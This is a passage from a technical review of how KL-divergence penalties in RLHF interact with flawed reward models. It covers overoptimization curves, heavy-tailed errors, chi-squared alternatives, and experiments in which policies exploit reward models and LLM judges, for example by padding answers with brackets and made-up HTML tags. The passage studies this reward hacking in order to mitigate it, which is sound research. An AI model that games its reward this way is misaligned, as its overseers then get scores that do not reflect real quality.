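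The team fitted four curves to the peak gold reward, each with a free intercept and slope. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains, for some of the ten settings they tested.

| Proxy, labels and method | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
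| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Growth in proportion to √ln M is hard to tell apart from growth in proportion to ln M because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M, and both imply steeply diminishing returns to data. Paired tests favored √ln M for the 1.7B and 4B proxies with exact labels but found no significant difference for the 0.6B proxy, where ln M fits the noisy-label runs slightly better.

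In the noisy-label runs, the team drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 preferences. The logarithmic pattern still held, though the fit was somewhat looser. This agrees with the theory, in which noise doesn't change the form of the law but increases the number of comparisons needed before it appears.

The good fit supports the law's shape more than its level. Best-of-8,192 uses 8.0 nats. At p = 1, the data limit would exceed 8.0 nats for any dataset larger than about 1,500 comparisons, and the bound would be flat over most of the range tested. The measured gains kept rising, so either p was effectively far below 1 or the proxies extracted much less from their data than the bound allows. p would have to be about 0.005 or less for the data limit to stay below 8.0 nats up to 300,000 comparisons. The fit absorbs this difference through its free intercept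 and slope. The rewards were also not quite Gaussian, as the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side for all four test prompts that the team examined.

Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to a developer's dataset. The team enlarged M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels, and adding comparisons on the same prompts could help less. The team also chose the best N using the gold reward, which a developer cannot do in an ordinary run.

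The law may also fail for small datasets. Gao and colleagues found that their GPT-3-based reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever the models' size. They described the effect of data beyond 2,000 comparisons as less clean than the effect of reward model size.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning probably gain less true quality per nat of KL than these figures suggest. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. Training makes many changes to the policy that increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the true reward. The policy can also move to responses that would not appear among 8,192 samples from the reference, on which the reward model's errors may be larger.

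### How many nats are worth spending

Divergence has costs of its own, such as lost skills, which a reward model may not register. Suppose for simplicity that each nat costs a fixed amount c of true quality. In the Gaussian case the net gain is ρσ√(2K) − cK, which is largest at

K = ρ²σ² / (2c²)

A poor reward model therefore lowers both the true quality gained per nat and the amount of KL worth using. With c = 0.3σ, the best KL is 4.5 nats at ρ = 0.9, for a net gain of 1.35σ, and 0.5 nats at ρ = 0.3, for a net gain of 0.15σ. Both the best KL and the net gain fall by a factor of nine when the correlation falls by a factor of three.

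Whether the developer has to adjust β to reach the best budget depends on the spread of the scores. If the reward model is calibrated, so that each score equals the expected true reward given what the labels reveal, the scores move closer together as the labels become less informative, and σ_r = ρσ. Setting β = c then gives the best budget at any correlation. Some compression of the scores is therefore appropriate when the labels are weak, and it does harm only when it exceeds what the labels justify. If the scores are instead the true reward plus noise, they spread out as the model gets worse. The best β is then c/ρ², or 1.2c at ρ = 0.9 and 11c at ρ = 0.3.

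Under these assumptions, a worse reward model does call for a smaller KL budget, as is commonly thought, and staying near the reference may be the best use of the available scores. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for their own model. Even if a proxy can contain only a few bits of information about the true reward, however small that limit is, some proxy within it improves on the starting policy when the optimization is weak enough.

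The small budget still gives a poor result compared with what a better reward model would allow. At ρ = 0.3, loosening the budget from 0.5 to 4.5 nats turns a net gain of 0.15σ into a net loss of 0.45σ. Raising ρ to 0.9 while keeping the budget at 0.5 nats increases the net gain to 0.75σ. Loosening the constraint increases the net gain only after ρ has been raised.

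## What happens when the constraint is loosened against a flawed reward model

With trained reward models, the true reward rises at first but eventually falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues measured this in October 2022, and later work on overoptimization builds on their curves. If proxy and true rewards are jointly Gaussian, a worse reward model yields less true reward per nat of KL divergence, but the true reward keeps rising as the policy moves further away.

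### Gold-reward curves

Human labels at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team replaced people with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and tracked its gold score, shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero.

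One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a confused answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

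With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold rewards closely fit

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose these forms because they fit the data and did not derive them from theory. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small divergences.

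For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b). The peak lies at a KL of a²/(4b²), and its height is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 after 4 nats. Raising b to 0.5 lowers the peak to 0.5 and moves it to 1 nat. A developer who still optimized to 4 nats with the proxy with b = 0.5 would end with a gold reward of zero, no better than the starting policy.

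For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b·d. Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same a for every proxy size, so only b differs between sizes. The KL at the peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

As the proxies got larger, b fell smoothly, so the policy could diverge further under a better reward model before gold reward declined. This agrees with the common intuition that a worse reward model needs a tighter constraint. A larger policy did not need a different KL budget. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL. The team tried only these two policy sizes.

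### What the KL penalty changed

All of these reinforcement-learning runs used a KL coefficient of zero, and the team measured the gold reward as the policy drifted. In a separate sweep, they varied the coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each.

A larger KL penalty coefficient made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. It did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

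If this result holds generally, β determines where on the curve a run ends but doesn't change the curve. Loosening the constraint then helps a run that would have stopped before the peak and harms one that would have stopped at or beyond it. The reward model determines the peak's location and height.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their sweep also covers only one proxy, so the result needs support from later sweeps in other setups. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows drift from the reference even when β is zero. This indirect limit appeared to produce less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and the team could not explain why.

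### Selecting noise and leaving the training distribution

Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of gold reward to two main causes. One is noise in the scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the proxy happens to overrate it, and choosing high-scoring responses selects for both. Independent Gaussian noise, as in the previous section, makes the gold curve flatter than the proxy curve but can't make the gold curve fall.

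They think the decline comes mostly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy can learn that more length is always better, and a policy trained on it will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. They had seen trained policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They think b mostly measures this second loss, while noise explains why a is smaller than the slope of the proxy curve. They did not measure the two effects separately.

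Real runs may do worse than the curves. The gold reward is a model's score, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that score and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for policies that can.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The curves show how much true quality was lost at each divergence, but not which errors a KL limit can contain. Kwa and colleagues found that this depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, however small. To prove that a KL limit cannot contain heavy-tailed errors, they gave a few extreme responses slightly more probability.

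For example, let the proxy score exceed x with probability 1/x³ under the reference, for any x above 1. Responses scoring above 100 then occur once in a million samples, and their average score is 150. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average proxy score by about 1.5 points and has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference. If the policy instead produces responses scoring above 10,000, and does so 0.01% of the time, the gain is again about 1.5 points, but the divergence is only 0.002 nats.

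The policy can produce extreme-scoring responses less and less often as their scores grow, so the KL needed for the same gain in average score shrinks toward zero. If errors cause the extreme scores, the true reward hardly changes, because 99.99% of the responses are the same as before. The optimal-policy formula also fails in this case because its normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite for every β. Even a very large penalty therefore leaves the objective without a best policy.

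The same strategy requires far more KL divergence when the scores have a Gaussian tail. Scores more than 100 standard deviations above the mean are so rare that producing them 1% of the time would use about 50 nats and raise the mean score by one standard deviation. Tilting the whole distribution toward higher scores achieves the same gain with half a nat.

Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must find these low-KL policies, which are one family among many that score well. They thought an ordinary penalized run would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They were more pessimistic about runs with a fixed KL budget, where a policy can raise the proxy reward further by making more severe errors if it makes them less often or lowers the quality of its responses. Once the proxy reward is large, they argue, sacrificing quality allows a much larger gain in proxy reward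 than making the errors less often. Bounding the reward rules out the heavy tail, but it can distort a true reward that has extreme values, such as a trader's profits.

One test of whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores used a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

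Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is good evidence that heavy tails were not a practical problem for Starling, although the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light tail in the scores also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors have a light tail.

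### Light-tailed errors that depend on the answer

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward should do no lasting harm, so they don't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that errors in practice probably depend on the true reward, so that responses with large positive errors tend to be bad.

A small example shows how this can produce the whole rise and fall without heavy tails or any average bias. Suppose that 90% of the reference's answers are plain. Their true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 10% are elaborate answers, each with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores these correctly on average, but with random errors whose standard deviation is 2. The optimal policy at each β is then as follows:

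| β | Elaborate answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 nats |
| 2 | 9% | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.16 nats |
| 1 | 15% | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.75 nats |
| 0.67 | 42% | 2.97 | 0.45 | 2.9 nats |
| 0.5 | 86% | 6.29 | −0.58 | 8.7 nats |

As the constraint is loosened, the policy first improves by choosing better plain answers. But the highest scores go to elaborate answers that the reward model greatly overrates, because scores for elaborate answers vary more, and a policy under a loose constraint shifts to these answers. The proxy reward rises throughout. A reward model that is unbiased for every kind of answer can therefore still cause overoptimization if its scores are noisier for the worse kind.

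### A bound from the chi-squared divergence

A different measure of drift does limit the damage without any assumption about tails or independence. Write e(y) for the proxy reward minus the true reward of response y, and w(y) for π(y)/π_ref(y). Moving from the reference to the policy changes the average error by the reference's average of (w − 1)·e. Since w − 1 averages to zero under the reference, subtracting the mean error from e makes no difference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

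change in average error ≤ √(χ² · Var(e))

Here Var(e) is the variance of the error under the reference, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the previous section, the average of (w − 1)². A developer who has some measure of true quality can estimate Var(e) from samples from the reference, and the bound then applies to any policy.

The bound is exact in the earlier example, where the reward model overrates a response by 50 points and the reference gives that response once in a million samples. The error variance is 0.0025. If the policy gives this response half the time, χ² is about 250,000, although the KL divergence is only 6.2 nats. The bound is then 25 points, which equals the actual change.

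No similar bound exists for KL. In each row of the following table, the error variance under the reference is about 1:

| Size of the error | Frequency under the reference | Frequency under the policy | Rise in average error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 points | 0.60 nats | 100 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 100 points | 0.13 nats | 10,000 |

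The damage grows tenfold from the first row to the second while the KL falls. Continuing the pattern can make the damage arbitrarily large and the KL arbitrarily small. Knowing only the variance of the errors is not enough to guarantee that a KL limit will contain the damage. The limit works if the errors have Gaussian tails, because the earlier ceiling of σ√(2K) then applies to them too, allowing a change of only about half a point at 0.13 nats.

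Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference by how each penalty grows with the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference's probability for a response. The KL penalty grows in proportion to it, and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. Other measures share chi-squared's advantage over KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* studies the Rényi divergences, a family that contains KL at order 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. It proves that limiting a divergence of order above 1 keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. In its experiments, which included attacks on the reward model with specific tokens, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to the gold reward than KL did.

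### A safer penalty that holds the policy tighter

With a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by (r(y) − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative. The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows linearly with the score r(y), whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1, the chi-squared multiplier is at most 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 this maximum is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

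Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct a case where this matters. In one version, the reference model gives a decent answer 50% of the time, an excellent one 0.5%, a terrible one 0.5%, and other worthless answers the rest. The true reward is 0.5 for the decent answer, 1 for the excellent one and 0 for all others. The preference data happen to contain neither rare answer, so a reward model that swaps their scores fits the data equally well.

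No method can find the excellent answer from such data, but a good one should at least produce a policy that favors the decent answer. With the best KL penalty (β = 0.22), the policy gives the decent answer 83% of the time. Halving β makes the terrible answer as common as the decent one and lowers the average true reward to 0.25, about the same as the reference policy's. With the best chi-squared penalty, the policy gives the decent answer 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which the KL penalty performs badly at every β.

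The same cap that limits errors also limits rare improvements. In the earlier example, the good answer starts at 1% and correctly scores 1 point higher than the mediocre one. At β = 0.22, the KL-penalized policy gives the good answer half the time, but the chi-squared-penalized policy gives it only 5.5% of the time and would need β = 0.02 to reach half. If the answer starts at 0.01%, the chi-squared penalty requires β = 0.0002, while the KL penalty requires only 0.11. A developer who suspects that the constraint is keeping the policy on mediocre answers would make the problem worse by switching to chi-squared at the same β.

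### Experiments with chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without any penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median over five random seeds was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them was smaller than the standard deviation across seeds in the KL runs (0.27). The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and did well over a wider range of coefficients.

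In the team's other environments, the choice of what to compare mattered more than the choice of divergence. One environment simulated giving insulin to diabetic patients. Penalizing differences in individual doses failed to improve on the starting policy under either divergence, because small changes in dose accumulated into dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing differences in the situations the policy reached, as well as its actions, cut the losses by about a third. The two approaches are the same when a model writes a single response to a prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

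Their lower bound on the true gain may be zero or negative for every policy, and they show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested their own method, χPO, on summarizing Reddit posts. They compared it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, treating β times the log-ratio as the score. χPO adds the probability ratio itself to the log-ratio, which brings in a chi-squared penalty alongside the KL one. The policy was a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline:

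| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The DPO column shows the effect of loosening the constraint with fixed data. Dividing β by ten cut the win rate from 55.8% to 14.7% after a single pass. χPO's win rate fell much less, but its best result was not better than DPO's by more than the margin of error. The same β also constrains the two methods differently, because χPO adds a second penalty, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL. Part of its advantage at β = 0.005 may therefore come from a tighter constraint.

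### Coverage

The chi-squared divergence also measures how well the reward model's data represent the policy's responses. Theorists define a policy's coverage coefficient C as the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, which equals 1 + χ². A larger C means worse coverage. If a policy always gives the same answer, C = 1/p, where p is that answer's probability under the reference. C is therefore 2 if the answer has a probability of 50% under the reference, and 100 if it has a probability of 1%.

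An error of size e on an answer with probability p adds only p·e² to the mean squared error. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 could therefore be wrong by a full point on an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a limit on every possible method. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. For any algorithm that uses the reward model, and any C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a case in which the algorithm falls short of a policy with coverage at most C by at least

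¼ · √C · ε

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25 points, whatever the choice of β, divergence or training algorithm. Reducing ε to 0.04 lowers this minimum to 0.1 points. Starting from a reference that gives better answers more often also lowers it, by reducing C.

They also show how a loose constraint fails in best-of-N sampling, where a larger N allows more drift. Their upper bound on the shortfall has two terms. One shrinks roughly as C/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as ε√N, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose with N at first and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Their remedy is to sample from the chi-squared-penalized policy. With β fixed, its accuracy stayed nearly level as N grew. The best β depends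 on C and ε, which a developer usually does not know.

The 2026 paper *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* extends the coverage argument to the prompts. It compares the policy's average proxy reward with its average true reward and proves that, for the same KL term, the gap is at most

√(1 + χ²) · ε

χ² measures how much the prompts and responses seen when the policy is used differ from those in the reward model's training data, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on that training data. If the policy raises an answer's probability from 1% to 50%, χ² is about 24, and an error of 0.1 points can grow fivefold to 0.5.

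The multiplier splits into a factor for the prompts and a factor for the policy. If the prompt factor is 2, the error can double even when the policy hasn't moved, and keeping the policy near the reference does not reduce that factor. The paper's full bound also includes the error from evaluating on a limited sample, which shrinks with more prompts and responses. Reducing the reward-shift term instead requires more accurate scores, or preference data closer to what the policy now writes.

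Many training programs also clip extreme log-ratios when estimating the KL penalty so that a few unusual samples don't destabilize the run. The paper counts clipping as a separate source of error that more evaluation data can't remove. Clipping also weakens the constraint where it matters most for rare errors, because the penalty stops growing for the responses furthest from the reference.

These coverage results describe worst cases, and ordinary errors can be much smaller. For a tilted policy with Gaussian scores, √(1 + χ²) equals e^K, so at a KL of 8 nats the bound allows the error to grow nearly 3,000-fold. But Gaussian errors would shift by at most four standard deviations at the same KL. The bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting the loss in a particular run.

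### Loosening the constraint on a trapped policy

Lowering β helps a policy trapped near a mediocre reference only if the reward model scores the better answers highest among the responses the policy can now reach. Suppose the reference gives a mediocre answer 98.9% of the time, a good one 1% and a bad one 0.1%. Compared with the mediocre answer, the good one is truly 1 point better and the bad one 1 point worse, but the reward model scores the good one only 0.2 points higher and the bad one 0.5 points higher.

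| Scores and β | Good answer | Bad answer | Average true reward, relative to the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed scores, β = 0.22 | 2.4% | 0.9% | +0.01 |
| Flawed scores, β = 0.10 | 6.1% | 12.3% | −0.06 |
| Flawed scores, β = 0.05 | 2.3% | 93.5% | −0.91 |
| Correct scores, β = 0.22 | 49% | 0% | +0.49 |

The constraint holds the policy back in the first row, and loosening it makes the good answer more common at first. But the good answer does not exceed 8% at any β, because the bad answer overtakes it. Correcting the scores lets the policy improve at the same β.

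If the bad answer did not exist, the compressed scores would be the reward model's only fault, and lowering β to 0.044 would make the good answer about half of all responses. With the bad answer present, the policy at that β gives the bad answer 98% of the time. A developer can use the data-dependent budget from the previous section to decide how far to loosen the constraint, but not to find out whether such a bad answer exists. Most small validation sets would not help either, since a sample of 300 reference responses to this prompt has about a 74% chance of not containing the bad answer.

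## Experiments that compare KL penalties under good and poor reward signals

A direct test of the claim would train the same policy with and without the KL penalty, on both a reliable and an unreliable reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) came close to this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The paper proposes penalizing large gradients instead of drift, so its KL runs are a baseline.

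### The same problems with an exact check and a weak judge

The team trained two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They used a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one set of runs, a program gave up to 2 points for a correct final answer. In the other, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters read the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and its correctness rating supplied the 2 points instead. Both sets also gave up to 3 points for formatting. Accuracy on the test problems was as follows:

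| Reward and policy size | Before training | No KL penalty | β = 0.05 | Change due to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | −7.9 points |
| Exact check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | −0.5 points |
| LLM judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | +3.5 points |
| LLM judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | +53.6 points |

The penalty hurt performance most where the reward was reliable. Where the reward was poor, the penalty prevented a collapse in the larger model, but the policy was still 17 points worse than the one trained with the same penalty on the exact check. For both models, replacing the judge with the exact check raised accuracy more than adding the penalty did.

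The 0.5B figures are averages over three random seeds. The loss of 7.9 points is several times the standard deviation across seeds, but the gain of 3.5 points is smaller than the 3.8-point standard deviation of the unpenalized runs, so the penalty may not have helped the 0.5B model. Each 1.5B figure comes from a single run, so a gap of half a point could easily be chance, though a gap of 54 points is unlikely to be.

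Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to get high scores from the judge by adding excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The reference model would rarely write such text, so a KL penalty should be good at discouraging it.

The loss under the exact check is harder to explain. By the optimal-policy formula, a reward advantage of 2 points at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^40, so the best policy for the penalized objective would almost always answer the training problems correctly. The penalty therefore did not lock the small model near its reference in the sense defined earlier. More likely, it slowed training, and the run ended before the policy had moved far enough. The small model also started at 3% accuracy and the larger one at 37.5%, so part of the difference between them may come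 from the quality of the reference.

For GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues reused a conservative β from their preference experiments instead of tuning it. A smaller β might therefore have hurt performance less under the exact check, and a larger one might have protected it more under the judge.

### Learned reward models

For those preference experiments, they used AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, chose between pairs of responses, and the team trained reward models on its choices. GPT-4.1 nano then also judged how often each trained policy beat a fixed set of reference responses:

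| Policy size | SFT model | No KL penalty | Best KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Here the penalty helped at every size. The runs lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, and the team stopped each one early based on its training win rate. If the penalty only had the effect of stopping a run sooner, as Gao and colleagues found in their sweep, early stopping should have made the two columns about equal. However, the team reported the best of five β values for each of the two smaller models and the best of two for the largest, which gives the penalized runs some advantage from selection.

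The penalty helped the 3B model most, adding 8.6 points, and that model probably had the best reward model. Each reward model started from the SFT model of the same size. The 3B reward model needed only 43,008 comparisons, whereas the smaller ones were too inaccurate to use until the team doubled the data. This fits the claim that a constraint helps more when the reward model is accurate, although the policy's size changed along with the reward model.

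To isolate the effect of accuracy, the team repeated the 1.5B pipeline twice more and plotted each policy's win rate against its reward model's accuracy. With the KL penalty, the policy trained on the most accurate reward model won 38.5% of comparisons, and the other two won 25.1% and 27.6%. Both gaps are larger than the 5.9 points that the penalty added at this size. However, each repeat also had a new SFT model and new comparisons, and the plot has no unpenalized runs, so it does not show whether the penalty's benefit depends on accuracy. Periodically resetting the reference, which lets the policy move further, beat the fixed reference by 3.9 points with the most accurate reward model but did worse with the other two. The fixed reference seems to have limited performance only when the reward model was accurate enough for further optimization to help.

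Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that smaller coefficients gave less protection. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model of the same size and a larger reward model as the gold reward. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. At β = 0.01, it peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then declined, and the final policy beat the human-written summaries 21.0% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the SFT model. As the policy drifted, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward chance (50%). A fairly good reward model can therefore become a poor one during a run if β is too small.

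Ackermann and colleagues trained the same Pythia model on the same task with the same gold reward model, but searched over β from 0.03 to 0.08. Their best penalized run reached a win rate of 62.2%, starting from an SFT model at 17.8%. Their constraint was several times stronger than the other study's, and their win rate was three times as high. The two studies differed in other respects, including how they trained the reward model, so β may not explain the whole difference.

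On AlpacaFarm, Ono and colleagues' policies, trained with ordinary GRPO-style updates, had lower win rates than their SFT models after the full training run. The 1.5B policy reached 26.9%, compared with 37.8% for its SFT model, and the 3B policy reached 42.3%, compared with 47.9%. The other team's penalized policies improved on the same dataset, possibly because of early stopping.

The KL penalty can look unnecessary in short runs. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on AlpacaFarm for 100 steps of PPO. The model won 48.2% of comparisons without a KL penalty and between 46.7% and 49.0% with one, depending on how they estimated the divergence. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trained only about 0.2% as many parameters as the model contains, and they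 suspected that LoRA itself restrained the policy. They lacked the hardware to check this by training the full model.

### A sweep in which no penalty helped

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, using scores from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that gave its rating without reasoning first. They compared KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. Every policy showed similar reward hacking when scored by the gold judge, a much larger model called gpt-oss-120b.

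The judge was accurate by ordinary standards. Fine-tuning on about 164,000 of the gold judge's ratings had raised its agreement with the gold judge on held-out responses from 41.7 to 87.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Its faults appeared only when a policy optimized against it, so a test on ordinary responses would have missed them.

The sweep differs in many ways from the GSM8K runs in which a penalty rescued the 1.5B model:

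| | Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | Llama-3.1, 8B |
| Judge | Qwen2.5, 1.5B, prompted only | Qwen3, 14B, fine-tuned |
| Correct answer in the judge's prompt | Yes | No |
| KL weight | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Scores divided by their standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Measure of true quality | Correct final answers | Gold judge's score |

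Neither team ran the experiments that would show which difference matters, so the explanations that follow are untested.

Training length is a strong candidate explanation for the differing results. Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps. If a penalty only delays collapse, it would look protective in a run that ends before the collapse and useless in one that continues past it. Extending the penalized GSM8K runs until their accuracy stopped changing would test this. Early stopping is a less likely explanation for the GSM8K results, because the reported accuracies come from the end of training, but it probably explains some of the good results on AlpacaFarm.

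Including the correct answer in the judge's prompt may also matter. A judge that can compare a response with the correct answer should grade most ordinary responses sensibly, so its worst errors will involve strange text, which a KL penalty can keep the policy from producing. Open-ended instructions have no such answer, so a judge may overrate responses that are quite likely under the reference model, and a policy can exploit these errors with little increase in KL. A simple test would be to give the GSM8K judge the same problems without their answers.

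Model size could have an effect in either direction. A larger policy may find more ways to fool a judge, but on GSM8K the larger of the two policies collapsed further without the penalty and gained more from it. Both policies are far smaller than the 8B model, so their results are weak evidence of how it behaves.

The KL weights constrained the policy less than they appear to. Standard GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so the scores that reach the policy always have a standard deviation of about 1. If they are roughly normal, the variance formula from earlier puts the optimal policy about 50 nats from the reference at a weight of 0.1 and about 200 nats away at 0.05. A weight of 1 would allow only half a nat, but the sweep only covered weights well below 1. Loose weights cannot be the whole explanation, because by the same formula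 β = 0.05 on GSM8K was no tighter, unless the scores there varied by much less than a point.

Late in training, nearly all responses approach the judge's top score, and the differences between their rewards become small. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these differences again, so the penalty does not gain weight relative to the reward. The variant of GRPO used on GSM8K omits the division, so the penalty counts for relatively more as the scores converge.

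### An accurate reward and a good reference

If the claim is right, a strong constraint will help when the reward is accurate and the reference is good. *ARMOR* offers the closest test. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition math problems with DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL term, and rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, rose to 37.1% after 140 steps, then fell even though the training reward kept rising.

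In this collapse, the policy learned solutions that worked on the training problems but did not carry over to new ones. Unlike in the collapses above, it was not exploiting a gap between a proxy and the true reward, because the training reward and the test both check the final answer. Ackermann and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained a 1.5B model on MATH, a harder set of problems, without a penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest group of questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%.

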